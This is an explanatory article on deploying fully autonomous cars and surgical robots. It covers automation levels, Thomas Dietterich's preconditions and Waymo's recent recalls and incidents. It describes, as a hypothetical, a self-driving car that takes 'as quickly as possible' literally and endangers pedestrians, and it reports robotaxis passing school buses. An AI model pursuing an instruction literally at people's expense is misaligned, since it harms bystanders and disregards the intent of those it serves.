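# Should fully autonomous cars and surgical robots be deployed before their risks are addressed?

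## What full autonomy means in a car and in an operating room

A fully autonomous machine does a whole task, including recovering when something goes wrong, with no person controlling it or standing ready to take over. Some cars now do this within set limits of place and weather, and they carry paying passengers every day. The robots in ordinary surgical use are not autonomous in this sense, and the best known, the da Vinci, moves its instruments only when a surgeon moves the controls. People in both fields disagree about whether machines should drive or operate by themselves before engineers and regulators have dealt with the risks.

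People disagree about deployment partly because both waiting and going ahead can lead to deaths. Drivers and surgeons make mistakes, often when they are tired, and machines do not tire. According to The Register's *Robo-surgeons, self-driving cars face similar legal, ethical headaches*, Yip and Das, two engineers in San Diego, made that argument for surgery in 2017 and compared it to the argument for driverless cars, though they still wanted a surgeon to watch the machine. Others worry about who is responsible for harm. Jacobs (2026), a surgeon, writes in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* that a driverless car by definition has no driver responsible for its passengers or anyone else on the road. If a robotic operation goes wrong, the blame might fall on the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer, and Jacobs wants that settled beforehand.

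The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has argued since 2015 that AI should not control high-stakes decisions, such as those in driving and surgery, until people have dealt with certain risks. He has also argued that nobody should ever build a fully autonomous system, because nobody would control it.

### The driving levels

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, using a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The driving task, as defined there, includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The level depends on how the system and the person divide this task and on who handles failures.

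| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping with failure | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | A person on call | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | None |

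Under SAE's definitions, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1. A driver-assistance system that also steers, while the driver supervises it, is Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

Level 3 is awkward because the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to take the wheel when the system requests it. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that meets a crash scene on a motorway and cannot get past it. Level 4 does not need this handover. Someone asleep at the wheel of a car using a Level 4 motorway feature is a passenger, and if they are still asleep when the motorway ends, the system must handle that too.

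If a fully autonomous car develops a fault, it falls back to what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely. In one of SAE's examples, a car driving itself around a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Stopping in the lane can also count if the fault leaves no better option.

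The operating limits, or "operational design domain", are the places, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the system to handle. They can be very narrow, as in SAE's hypothetical vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A level means little without these limits. Although airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. A Level 5 car would have to handle any road and any conditions that a typically skilled driver could.

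A robotaxi is Level 4, which SAE illustrates with a driverless car that carries ride-hailing customers inside a mapped boundary. Remote assistance does not lower the level, because the car still does the driving. If a car has stopped in front of an object, for example, a remote worker can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. If the worker had to stand ready to steer and brake, the car would be Level 3.

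Private ownership does not change the level either. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and plans the first deliveries for December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The owner cannot take over the driving, so the car is Level 4 if no remote driver has to stand by. An owner using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in an ordinary Tesla is still the driver.

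A car's manufacturer assigns its level on the SAE scale according to what the system is designed to do, and no test can establish it. A high level is therefore not evidence that the car drives well. SAE also discourages the word "control" because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. Saying that the driver lacks control can wrongly suggest that no human authority remains. This ambiguity is relevant to Dietterich's second claim.

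### The surgical levels

Surgery had no such scale until *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), published in *Science Robotics*, proposed one that also runs from 0 to 5.

At Level 0, the robot only follows the surgeon's commands. This level includes teleoperated surgical robots, even those that shrink the surgeon's movements. At Level 1, the surgeon still has continuous control, but the robot guides or restrains the surgeon's hand, for example with "virtual fixtures", which are software boundaries that keep a tool out of places it should not go. At Level 2, the robot carries out a specific task under supervision. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should run, and the robot sews them while the surgeon watches and steps in if needed.

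A Level 3 robot works out one or more plans, and a person approves or selects one. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the TSolution One, which plans a joint replacement around the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone while the surgeon supervises. A Level 4 robot would make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, which Yang and colleagues compare to a trainee surgeon operating while a senior colleague watches. A Level 5 robot would perform an entire operation without a human, which Yang and colleagues called science fiction in 2017.

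The same level number means different things on the two scales. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within its operating limits, but a qualified doctor still supervises a Level 4 surgical robot. Full autonomy therefore begins at Level 4 on the road, within those limits, and only at Level 5 in the operating room. Yang and colleagues also define no counterpart to the safe fallback. Their levels depend mostly on who makes the decisions, while the step from Level 3 to Level 4 in driving depends on who handles failures.

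Surgeons disagree about how autonomous existing machines are. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1 and Yang puts it at Level 0, but only because Lee's scale starts at 1. The disagreement over bone-milling robots is bigger. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put them at Level 4 because the machine removes the bone instead of the surgeon's hand, and Jacobs likewise writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4. A lower level seems right under Yang's wording, since a milling robot carries out a plan the surgeon has already approved and makes no medical decisions while it cuts.

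### How a da Vinci works

The American company Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first cleared it for keyhole surgery in 2000. It has a console for the surgeon, a bedside cart with three or four jointed arms, and a second cart for supporting equipment such as the light source.

*Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* (Kakar, Das and colleagues, 2011) describes an operation with a surgical robot. Before using the robot, the team positions the anaesthetised patient, and an assisting surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas and makes a few small incisions, each with a port for an instrument. Staff then dock the robot's arms to the ports. One arm carries a double camera, and the others carry instruments for cutting, gripping and stitching. The chief surgeon sits at a console a little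 away from the table and sees a separate camera image with each eye, which gives a sense of depth.

The surgeon holds controls rather like joysticks. When a hand moves, a computer signals an instrument to move with it. The computer first filters out oscillations faster than six a second, which removes tremor, and scales down the remaining movement by up to 5 to 1, so that a five-centimetre hand movement can become one centimetre at the instrument's tip. According to *Robotic Surgery in Otolaryngology and Head and Neck Surgery*, a pedal disengages the hand controls from the robot's arms, so the surgeon can shift grip without moving anything inside the body.

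Early models gave surgeons no sense of touch, so surgeons had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA has cleared, can measure the force on the tissue and pass some of that feeling back to the surgeon's hands (Brusco, 2024).

Filtering and scaling do not make the machine autonomous, because they only alter a movement that the surgeon has already made. If the surgeon's hands are still, so are the instruments. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says that such a device is not a robot because it cannot operate without direct human control. Yip and Das noted in 2017, however, that the da Vinci was capable of autonomous behaviour but had not been approved for such use.

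### What is in use in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to company figures in UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

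That fleet is very unevenly spread. In September, Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) reproduced Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars across over 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area, but only dozens of cars each in Denver and San Antonio. The operating limits can also shrink again. Waymo stopped its San Antonio service for five months after cars became stuck on flooded roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

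Tesla's service is smaller and harder to measure. The company took the safety operators out of its Austin robotaxis in January 2026 and has since expanded to other cities in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacks the permits for driverless rides, people drive its cars. The Cybercab began public rides in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. In early December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether the total included miles with a human supervisor on board. The size of the fleet is also unclear. A crowd-sourced tracker put the whole fleet at just over 1,300, while the Texas register alone listed 1,507 Teslas in November, against 1,321 Waymos. As Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes, registration does not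 mean a car is carrying riders. These figures are all American; Chinese companies, including Baidu, also run driverless taxis.

The surgical robots in wide use are still teleoperated. According to Jacobs, surgeons have performed more than 12 million procedures with one of them, the da Vinci. Few robots carry out steps by themselves, and those that do are specialised. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023 and placed 42 at Level 1 of their scale, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Besides the TSolution One, those that carry out steps themselves include the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplant.

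Lee's definition of a surgical robot leaves out some older automation. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues count these lasers among the autonomous devices that medicine accepted without calling them autonomous. They also include radiosurgery machines, which deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. Some dental robots drill the jawbone for an implant under a clinician's supervision, and *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* classifies them as Level 2.

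In Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now*, surgical roboticist Pierre Dupont explains that bone suits a machine because its dimensions are known in advance and it stays put. A clinician can plan every cut on a computer, and the robot only has to follow the plan. Soft tissue stretches and shifts when pulled. Surgeons learn from experience how hard they can squeeze it and how deep a needle should go, and engineers find that knowledge much harder to put into a model. Robots have gone further in experiments than in hospitals, where no surgical robot in routine use performs a whole soft-tissue operation without a surgeon.

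### When the machine cannot go on

A car in difficulty can usually stop. Stopping is not always safe, for example on a flooded road or in a fast lane, but at the side of most streets the car can wait for help and its passengers can get out.

An operation often has no such safe stopping point. A patient with a half-removed organ or a bleeding vessel is still in danger when the instruments stop moving, and withdrawing them leaves the work undone. Restarting a teleoperated robot after a fault can require staff to free any instrument that is gripping tissue and take every instrument out of the body first. Kakar and colleagues want staff trained to detach the robot from the patient quickly in an emergency. The team can then finish by another technique, but Intuitive warns in its *Important safety information* that switching can lengthen the operation and the time under anaesthesia, and could lead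 to more complications.

Bringing a patient to a safe state also takes a surgeon, and with a da Vinci robot one is already at the console. A fully autonomous surgical robot would have to do this by itself, because if it relied on a surgeon standing by, it would not be fully autonomous.

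## The conditions Dietterich set before deployment

Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when he began to publish on these risks in 2015. He stated his conditions between 2014 and 2018 in interviews, essays, an address and a short note on organisations, but never in a single list. In some places he says what people must do before they hand control to a machine, and in others he only asks for more research.

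### Software that works, or fails safely

GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) summarises an interview in GiveWell's own words. Dietterich said people needed to discuss how to regulate self-driving cars and how to certify the safety of systems that learn and adapt, including AI in medical devices. An inspector can test a fixed product once, but a system that keeps learning after approval may come to behave differently from the version the inspector tested. He also described "mixed autonomy" machines, which work alone but consult a person on difficult decisions. Their designers' main problem is getting the machine to recognise that a decision is difficult. At this stage he raised questions but set no conditions for deployment.

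In January 2015, Dietterich published an essay, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, with Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and former president of the AAAI. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) noted that several companies were already working on cars that could drive themselves with partial or no human oversight. In the extracts that the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger reproduces, they named three risks: faulty software, cyberattacks and instructions that the machine takes too literally. They wrote that researchers had to redouble their efforts on software quality because AI was becoming more complex and was moving into "automobiles, surgical robots, and weapons systems".

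Dietterich and Horvitz were stricter about cyberattacks. They wrote that people "must be much more confident" that AI can survive large-scale attacks before putting it in control of high-stakes decisions. They thought AI software was as vulnerable as other software, but an attacker who gets into a system that drives cars can do far more damage.

A month later Dietterich set a similar condition for bugs. He told the technology site Digital Trends that the biggest risks were bugs, cyberattacks and user interface problems, and that before computers control high-stakes decisions, software "must be carefully validated to ensure that these problems do not arise" (reprinted in Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog*, 2015). Taken literally, this condition would rule out every complex program, because testing can find bugs but cannot show that none remain.

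In March Dietterich asked for something more achievable, systems that "can still function safely even when the AI components commit errors", according to *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), a statement from his university. This condition assumes that errors will happen and requires the rest of the machine to limit the harm. A car would meet it if a separate, radar-triggered brake stopped the car when the pedestrian-recognition software missed someone at dusk. For a bone-milling robot, the equivalent might be a stop that keeps the cutter away from a nerve even when the cutting plan is wrong.

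*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), the longer version of the January essay, came out in October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. It said that AI needed careful testing and validation similar to what engineers do for autopilot and spacecraft software. Dietterich and Horvitz saw extra difficulty in guaranteeing that a system built by machine learning behaves properly, and in making it perform well even when its inputs are surprising or confusing. One remedy they suggested was a second process that checks the system's behaviour against the designers' intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

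Their condition on cyberattacks also changed slightly. In January people had to be "much more confident" that AI could survive an attack, meaning more confident than they were in 2015. In October people had to be "confident", meaning sufficiently confident, with no level specified. They added that an attacker could change a system's behaviour without breaking its software, by tampering with its training data or with the preferences its designers had built in.

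### The drive to the airport

Dietterich and Horvitz named another class of risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the story of a boy who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. They imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and the car taking this literally. In the January version, the car drives at 300 miles an hour and runs over pedestrians. The October version lowers the speed to 125, which still puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk. Dietterich used the example again in an address printed in 2017, adding that such a car might break the law or kill its passengers.

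This car does what the passenger asked without malfunctioning, but the passenger left out conditions that no one would think to mention to a taxi driver, such as keeping to the speed limit and arriving safely. Dietterich and Horvitz therefore wanted AI systems to reason about what people intend and to assess whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable. They also wanted systems to stop and "ask for directions" when necessary, and to stay open to correction.

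A speed cap would prevent the literal version of the accident. Mistakes in the designers' instructions are harder to prevent. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, but engineers decide how the car should weigh arriving late against pulling into a slightly riskier gap in traffic. If they get that balance wrong, the car will pursue the wrong goal on every trip.

In surgery, the risk of a misread instruction depends on how much the surgeon delegates. A da Vinci robot copies the surgeon's hand movements, so it has no broad instruction to misread. A bone-milling robot follows a cutting plan, which the surgeon can inspect before it starts. A robot told only to remove a tumour would have to work out which nerves and vessels the surgeon would want to spare, and how much healthy tissue to remove. Stopping to ask would take time that the patient may not have.

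### Handover between person and machine

The fourth class of risk in the October essay concerns systems where control must pass quickly between a person and a machine. Dietterich and Horvitz cited airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood what was happening. Someone who has not been paying very close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation and can make poor decisions. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI could help by predicting when it would need a person and giving that person the critical information in time.

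On the road, this condition matters most for Level 3 cars, which depend on a handover, and for Level 2 cars whose drivers have stopped paying attention. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so it avoids this form of the risk. But Dietterich said in September 2015 that people should never create fully autonomous systems, according to FedScoop's *Why AI’s future is risky (but not scary)* (2015). He thought part of the answer was to design the person and the machine together as one system.

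A surgeon at a da Vinci console keeps control throughout normal use, so the robot never has to hand it back. The risk arises when a robot carries out a step by itself and the surgeon has to interrupt it.

### Models that are wrong or incomplete

By 2017 Dietterich's concerns extended beyond faulty programs to systems with wrong or incomplete knowledge. In his presidential address to the AAAI, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) argued that the technology was "not yet sufficiently robust" for several high-stakes uses: self-driving cars, robotic surgical assistants, automated stock trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons. He said such systems have to withstand mistakes by their human operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their model of the world, and things the model leaves out.

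The last two are easy to confuse. A car's model is wrong if its map shows a kerb half a metre from its true position, and incomplete if the car meets a kind of object that its designers never represented. Dietterich calls such an object an unknown unknown. He distinguishes it from a known unknown, such as the speed of a half-hidden cyclist, which the system can represent as uncertain and reason about. In a 2015 video interview for Communications of the ACM, he had given a medical example, saying that a system that makes recommendations about patients should be prepared for one who has a new disease.

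Dietterich gives two reasons why engineers cannot make the model complete. One is that there is always more to include. To predict whether a car will start, a system needs to know about the fuel, the battery and the working order of every part, and also that nobody has put a potato in the tailpipe. No one can list all the preconditions of an action, which AI researchers call the qualification problem, or all of its consequences, which is the ramification problem.

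The other reason comes from the theory of machine learning, which Dietterich summarises roughly as

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data.

If engineers make a model twice as complex, they need about twice as much data to keep the same error rate. A model of everything would need an impossible amount. With limited data, they do better with a simpler model that deliberately leaves things out.

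Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. His condition for deploying a car or a surgical robot therefore has to be that it can handle failures of its model. Most of the address surveys technical methods for achieving this.

He thought the choice was difficult. In the same address, he said that autonomous cars could greatly reduce the number of deaths from human error. Two years earlier, he and Horvitz had written that existing technology could save many thousands of lives, including some lost on the roads and to medical mistakes. But computer vision systems sometimes make errors that no human would make, and in the address he asked, without giving an answer, how many of these society would tolerate.

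In his address, Dietterich distinguished the teleoperated surgical robots already in use from those engineers were starting to build. He was concerned with the near-complete automation of certain subtasks, such as laser eye surgery, knee surgery and the stitching of soft tissue. He saw great potential for better results, but also a danger to patients from flaws in how the machine perceives, reasons or moves.

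He does not name the da Vinci in that passage, but his slides for another talk that year, *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), include the label "DaVinci" on a page headed "Automated Surgical Assistants". The heading fits the da Vinci badly because a surgeon controls the robot from a console. Even so, its software can contain bugs, an attacker might get into it, and the surgeon can make a mistake. The conditions about understanding people's intentions and coping with an incomplete model hardly apply, because the surgeon does both.

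### The organisation around the machine

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) added a condition about people. He argued that powerful technology magnifies human failures, and he named self-driving cars and surgical robots among the applications where an error could be catastrophic. He took his model from studies of high-reliability organisations, such as those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which have very few accidents partly because they study every near miss. He wrote that people should not deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot possibly achieve high reliability.

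Dietterich used face recognition as his example. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of the total. Dietterich thought the force could still use such a system reliably if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. He could not imagine reliable use in a body camera, where a single officer facing someone who might be armed would have no time to check an alarm. Both cases could involve the same software, so testing the software alone could not settle whether to deploy it.

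This condition applies differently to cars and surgical robots. Waymo runs its own fleet, so an inspector could study one company and its remote staff. A privately owned Cybercab will be harder to judge, because a household may be partly responsible for its upkeep. A surgical robot's manufacturer supplies many hospitals, each with its own surgeons, nurses and technicians, so a robot that one hospital uses reliably may be unsafe in another.

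Dietterich gives a weaker and a stronger version of this condition in the same short note. The weaker version excludes only settings where high reliability is impossible. In his closing sentence he goes further, saying people should "only deploy AI technology in organizations that maintain high reliability". A new robotaxi company with no record would meet the weaker version, since nothing prevents it from becoming reliable, but it could hardly meet the stronger one. He kept both versions in the revised text that AIhub published as *Robust human organizations* (2019).

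### Which conditions come before deployment

His wording shows how much weight each condition will bear.

| Condition | What it demands | Dietterich's wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated software | Thorough checks for bugs and interface problems | "must be carefully validated", before computers take control | Precondition |
| Surviving cyberattack | Safe operation under a large-scale attack | "must be confident", before AI takes control | Precondition |
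| Safety despite AI errors | Other parts of the system limit the harm | "We need to" create such systems | Design requirement |
| Grasp of intentions | The machine works out what people mean and asks if unsure | AI systems "must know when to stop" | Design requirement |
| Safe handover | The person taking over understands the situation | AI methods "can help" | Mostly a call for research |
| Robustness to wrong and incomplete models | Acceptable behaviour when the model fails | "not yet sufficiently robust" | A judgement that the technology was not ready |
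| Reliable organisation | People and machine together make very few serious errors | "only deploy" in such organisations | Precondition |

The February 2015 precondition also covers some of the risk of a bad handover. Software validation was supposed to rule out interface problems, among others, and a confusing interface can spoil a handover.

The table omits the fifth class of risk in the October 2015 essay, the effect of automation on jobs and wealth, because it is not a condition on deployment. Dietterich and Horvitz treated it as a matter for economic policy. Even a robotaxi that never crashed could put taxi drivers out of work.

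In the 2017 address, Dietterich was much blunter about weapons than about cars or surgical robots. He said that "we should not deploy autonomous weapons systems" until people could give strong guarantees for the human and the robot together, and he favoured a treaty to ban them. He also pointed out that offensive weapons, unlike his other examples, exist to do damage and kill people, which might explain why he was blunter about them.

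In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) also wrote that people must not grant autonomy to systems they do not understand and cannot control. He was discussing machines that design new machines and give them resources, and he said that existing uses of AI, such as robot control, posed no risk of that chain reaction. The statement is therefore weak evidence of his view on driverless taxis.

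Dietterich's conditions are more than advice, though he did not call for a ban on driverless cars. He and Horvitz wrote the cyberattack condition for all high-stakes decisions, and in January 2015 they gave driving cars as an example. It follows that people should not put AI in control of a car until the condition is met. The same reasoning applies to a robot that cuts or stitches by itself, but not to a da Vinci robot operated by a surgeon, because the AI is not in control.

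### What "confident" and "addressed" leave undefined

Dietterich attached no number to any of these conditions. He gave no maximum rate of deaths or injuries for cars or surgical robots, and he did not say whether the machines should match an average human, match a very good one or do better than both. In the 2017 address he called an error rate of just over 20% unacceptably high, but that was for a program that identified stream insects.

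"Confident" also leaves open who has to be confident. A manufacturer's engineers know the system best but have the most to gain from approving it. A regulator is more independent but usually knows less about the system. "Survive" is unclear too. If an attack made a fleet of robotaxis pull over and stop, the passengers might be unharmed and the company could reasonably say the cars had survived. But stopping would not be enough for a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

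One of Dietterich's definitions sets a higher standard. In his slides for the talk *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI robust if it "remains safe and successful" through seven kinds of trouble, including sensor failures, breakdowns in human teams and cyberattacks. A robotaxi that parks at the roadside with a broken sensor is safe but not successful, because it hasn't taken its passenger to their destination. Dietterich presented the definition as a goal for research. If regulators made it a condition for deployment, they would have to reject cars that handle failure in a way most people would accept.

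Dietterich's highest standard appears in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, which quotes him as saying that in high-risk areas "we want to be absolutely sure" of not colliding with a pedestrian or a human worker. This is a reasonable aim for engineers, but requiring it before deployment would keep every car off the road, including those with human drivers.

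His recent work uses a more practical measure. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Princeton University's announcement of his May 2026 talk, includes methods for estimating the probability of harm in normal operation. Such an estimate could define "confident" precisely, for instance as meaning that harm is very unlikely to exceed a stated rate. Someone would still have to choose that rate, which is the question about tolerable errors he left open in 2017.

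"Addressed" is even less precise. It could mean that people are working on the risks or that they have solved them. Dietterich and Horvitz used it in the first sense in October 2015, when they wrote that current research was already addressing the first four of their risks. They cannot have meant that this was enough for deployment, because companies could then have put AI in control of cars that same month, and they also insisted that people must first be confident that these systems could withstand cyberattacks. Dietterich's argument about incomplete models rules out the second sense as a condition, because there will always be something the designers have not thought of.

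Dietterich has since moved towards a third reading, in which people keep risks under control for as long as the machine is in use. In slides for a 2025 version of the Princeton talk, he wrote that "Design is never finished". For the 2026 version he adopted the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a continuing effort to keep a system stable against disturbances, including new hazards, budget cuts, staff turnover and changes in regulation. On this view, a company could meet every condition when it launched a robotaxi service and fail a year later, after laying off the people who investigated near misses. A hospital could also fail if the nurses who knew how to detach the robot in an emergency left and nobody trained their replacements.

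## Software faults, cyberattacks and the organisations that run the machines

Robotaxis and surgical robots have been in use long enough to test three of Dietterich's conditions: validated software, resistance to cyberattack and a reliable organisation. The evidence is most plentiful for software in cars, because American law requires companies to report safety defects to the regulator.

### Why nobody can check a learned driver line by line

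Dietterich and Horvitz wanted engineers to test AI about as carefully as they test an autopilot. Engineers first write down what an autopilot must do, such as hold a set altitude, and programmers then write code that does it. Under DO-178C, the guidance aviation regulators use for aircraft software, reviewers trace the code back to those requirements. For the most critical software, they also test every condition that can change a decision.

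A driverless car contains ordinary code, but it relies on neural networks to recognise objects and predict how they will move. Engineers train a network on labelled examples, and the training adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until the output is usually right. No line of code in the network defines a pedestrian, so a reviewer has no such line to check against a requirement. Engineers can't write a complete requirement either, because nobody can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of camera pixels.

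This makes failures hard to predict. Missy Cummings, an engineer who began advising the US road-safety regulator in 2021, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved.

Engineers therefore rely on indirect checks. They replay recorded drives in simulation with changes, such as a faster cyclist or a car that brakes later, and run each new software release through thousands of these scenes. They can only simulate situations they have thought of or that a car has already encountered.

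A runtime monitor, the kind of second process that Dietterich and Horvitz suggested, checks the main system's plan while the car is driving and can brake if the planned path runs into something. In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, the car's model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A monitor using the lidar alone might have stopped the car. But if a monitor brakes too readily, the car may stop for no reason and be hit from behind.

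Companies can bring this evidence together in a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published by the American standards body UL in 2020, describes what a safety case should contain. The company makes a claim, for example that its cars are acceptably safe without a driver in Phoenix, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. The standard lists hazards the company has to consider and calls for an independent assessment and continued checks after launch. It does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable rate of deaths, and American companies can choose whether to follow it.

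Teleoperated surgical robots are easier to verify than driverless cars. A da Vinci robot uses known geometry to convert the surgeon's hand movements into instrument movements, so engineers can specify the correct output for a given input and test for it. It can still malfunction, but its basic motion control does not depend on a neural network recognising tissue. A robot that chose its own cuts in soft tissue would present inspectors with the same problem as a driverless car.

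### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

A company must notify the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a safety defect even if it has already repaired every vehicle, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. A robotaxi recall therefore seldom involves a garage. The company usually sends new software to the cars, often before it files the recall. Waymo's main recalls between May 2025 and July 2026 were:

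| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | New software, on all cars by late December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Tighter operating limits from 20 April 2026, with a final repair to follow |
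| July 2026 | Drove into construction zones on motorways | 3,871 | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |

The barrier fault led to at least seven low-speed crashes and no injuries. The school-bus fault was potentially much worse. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and after that a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The repair gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way.

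Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the repair. Police for the Austin school district told Fox Business that on 1 December a Waymo had passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). They had asked Waymo to stop operating until it solved the problem, and it had refused. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after the repair, and that the agency began investigating in November 2026 whether the repair was adequate. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

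At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Waymo made this error even though its software had stopped and requested help, as Dietterich wanted machines to do.

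The construction-zone repair did not last either. In April 2026 Waymos drove past signs closing motorway ramps in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven of them drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these errors to the system either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off motorways, changed the software and began returning them on 25 June.

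On 5 November three driverless Waymos entered another construction zone. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended motorway rides in every city that had them. On 19 November it filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerned closed motorway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision, and Waymo had already updated the software.

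Waymo's first remedy for flooding was to keep cars away from faster roads when and where floods were more likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a warning. One passenger's car got stuck three times on a single trip, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out twice, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The recall covered only faster roads, so not every stranded car shows that the remedy failed. But a limit based on weather warnings cannot help when flooding starts before a warning is issued, as it did in Atlanta.

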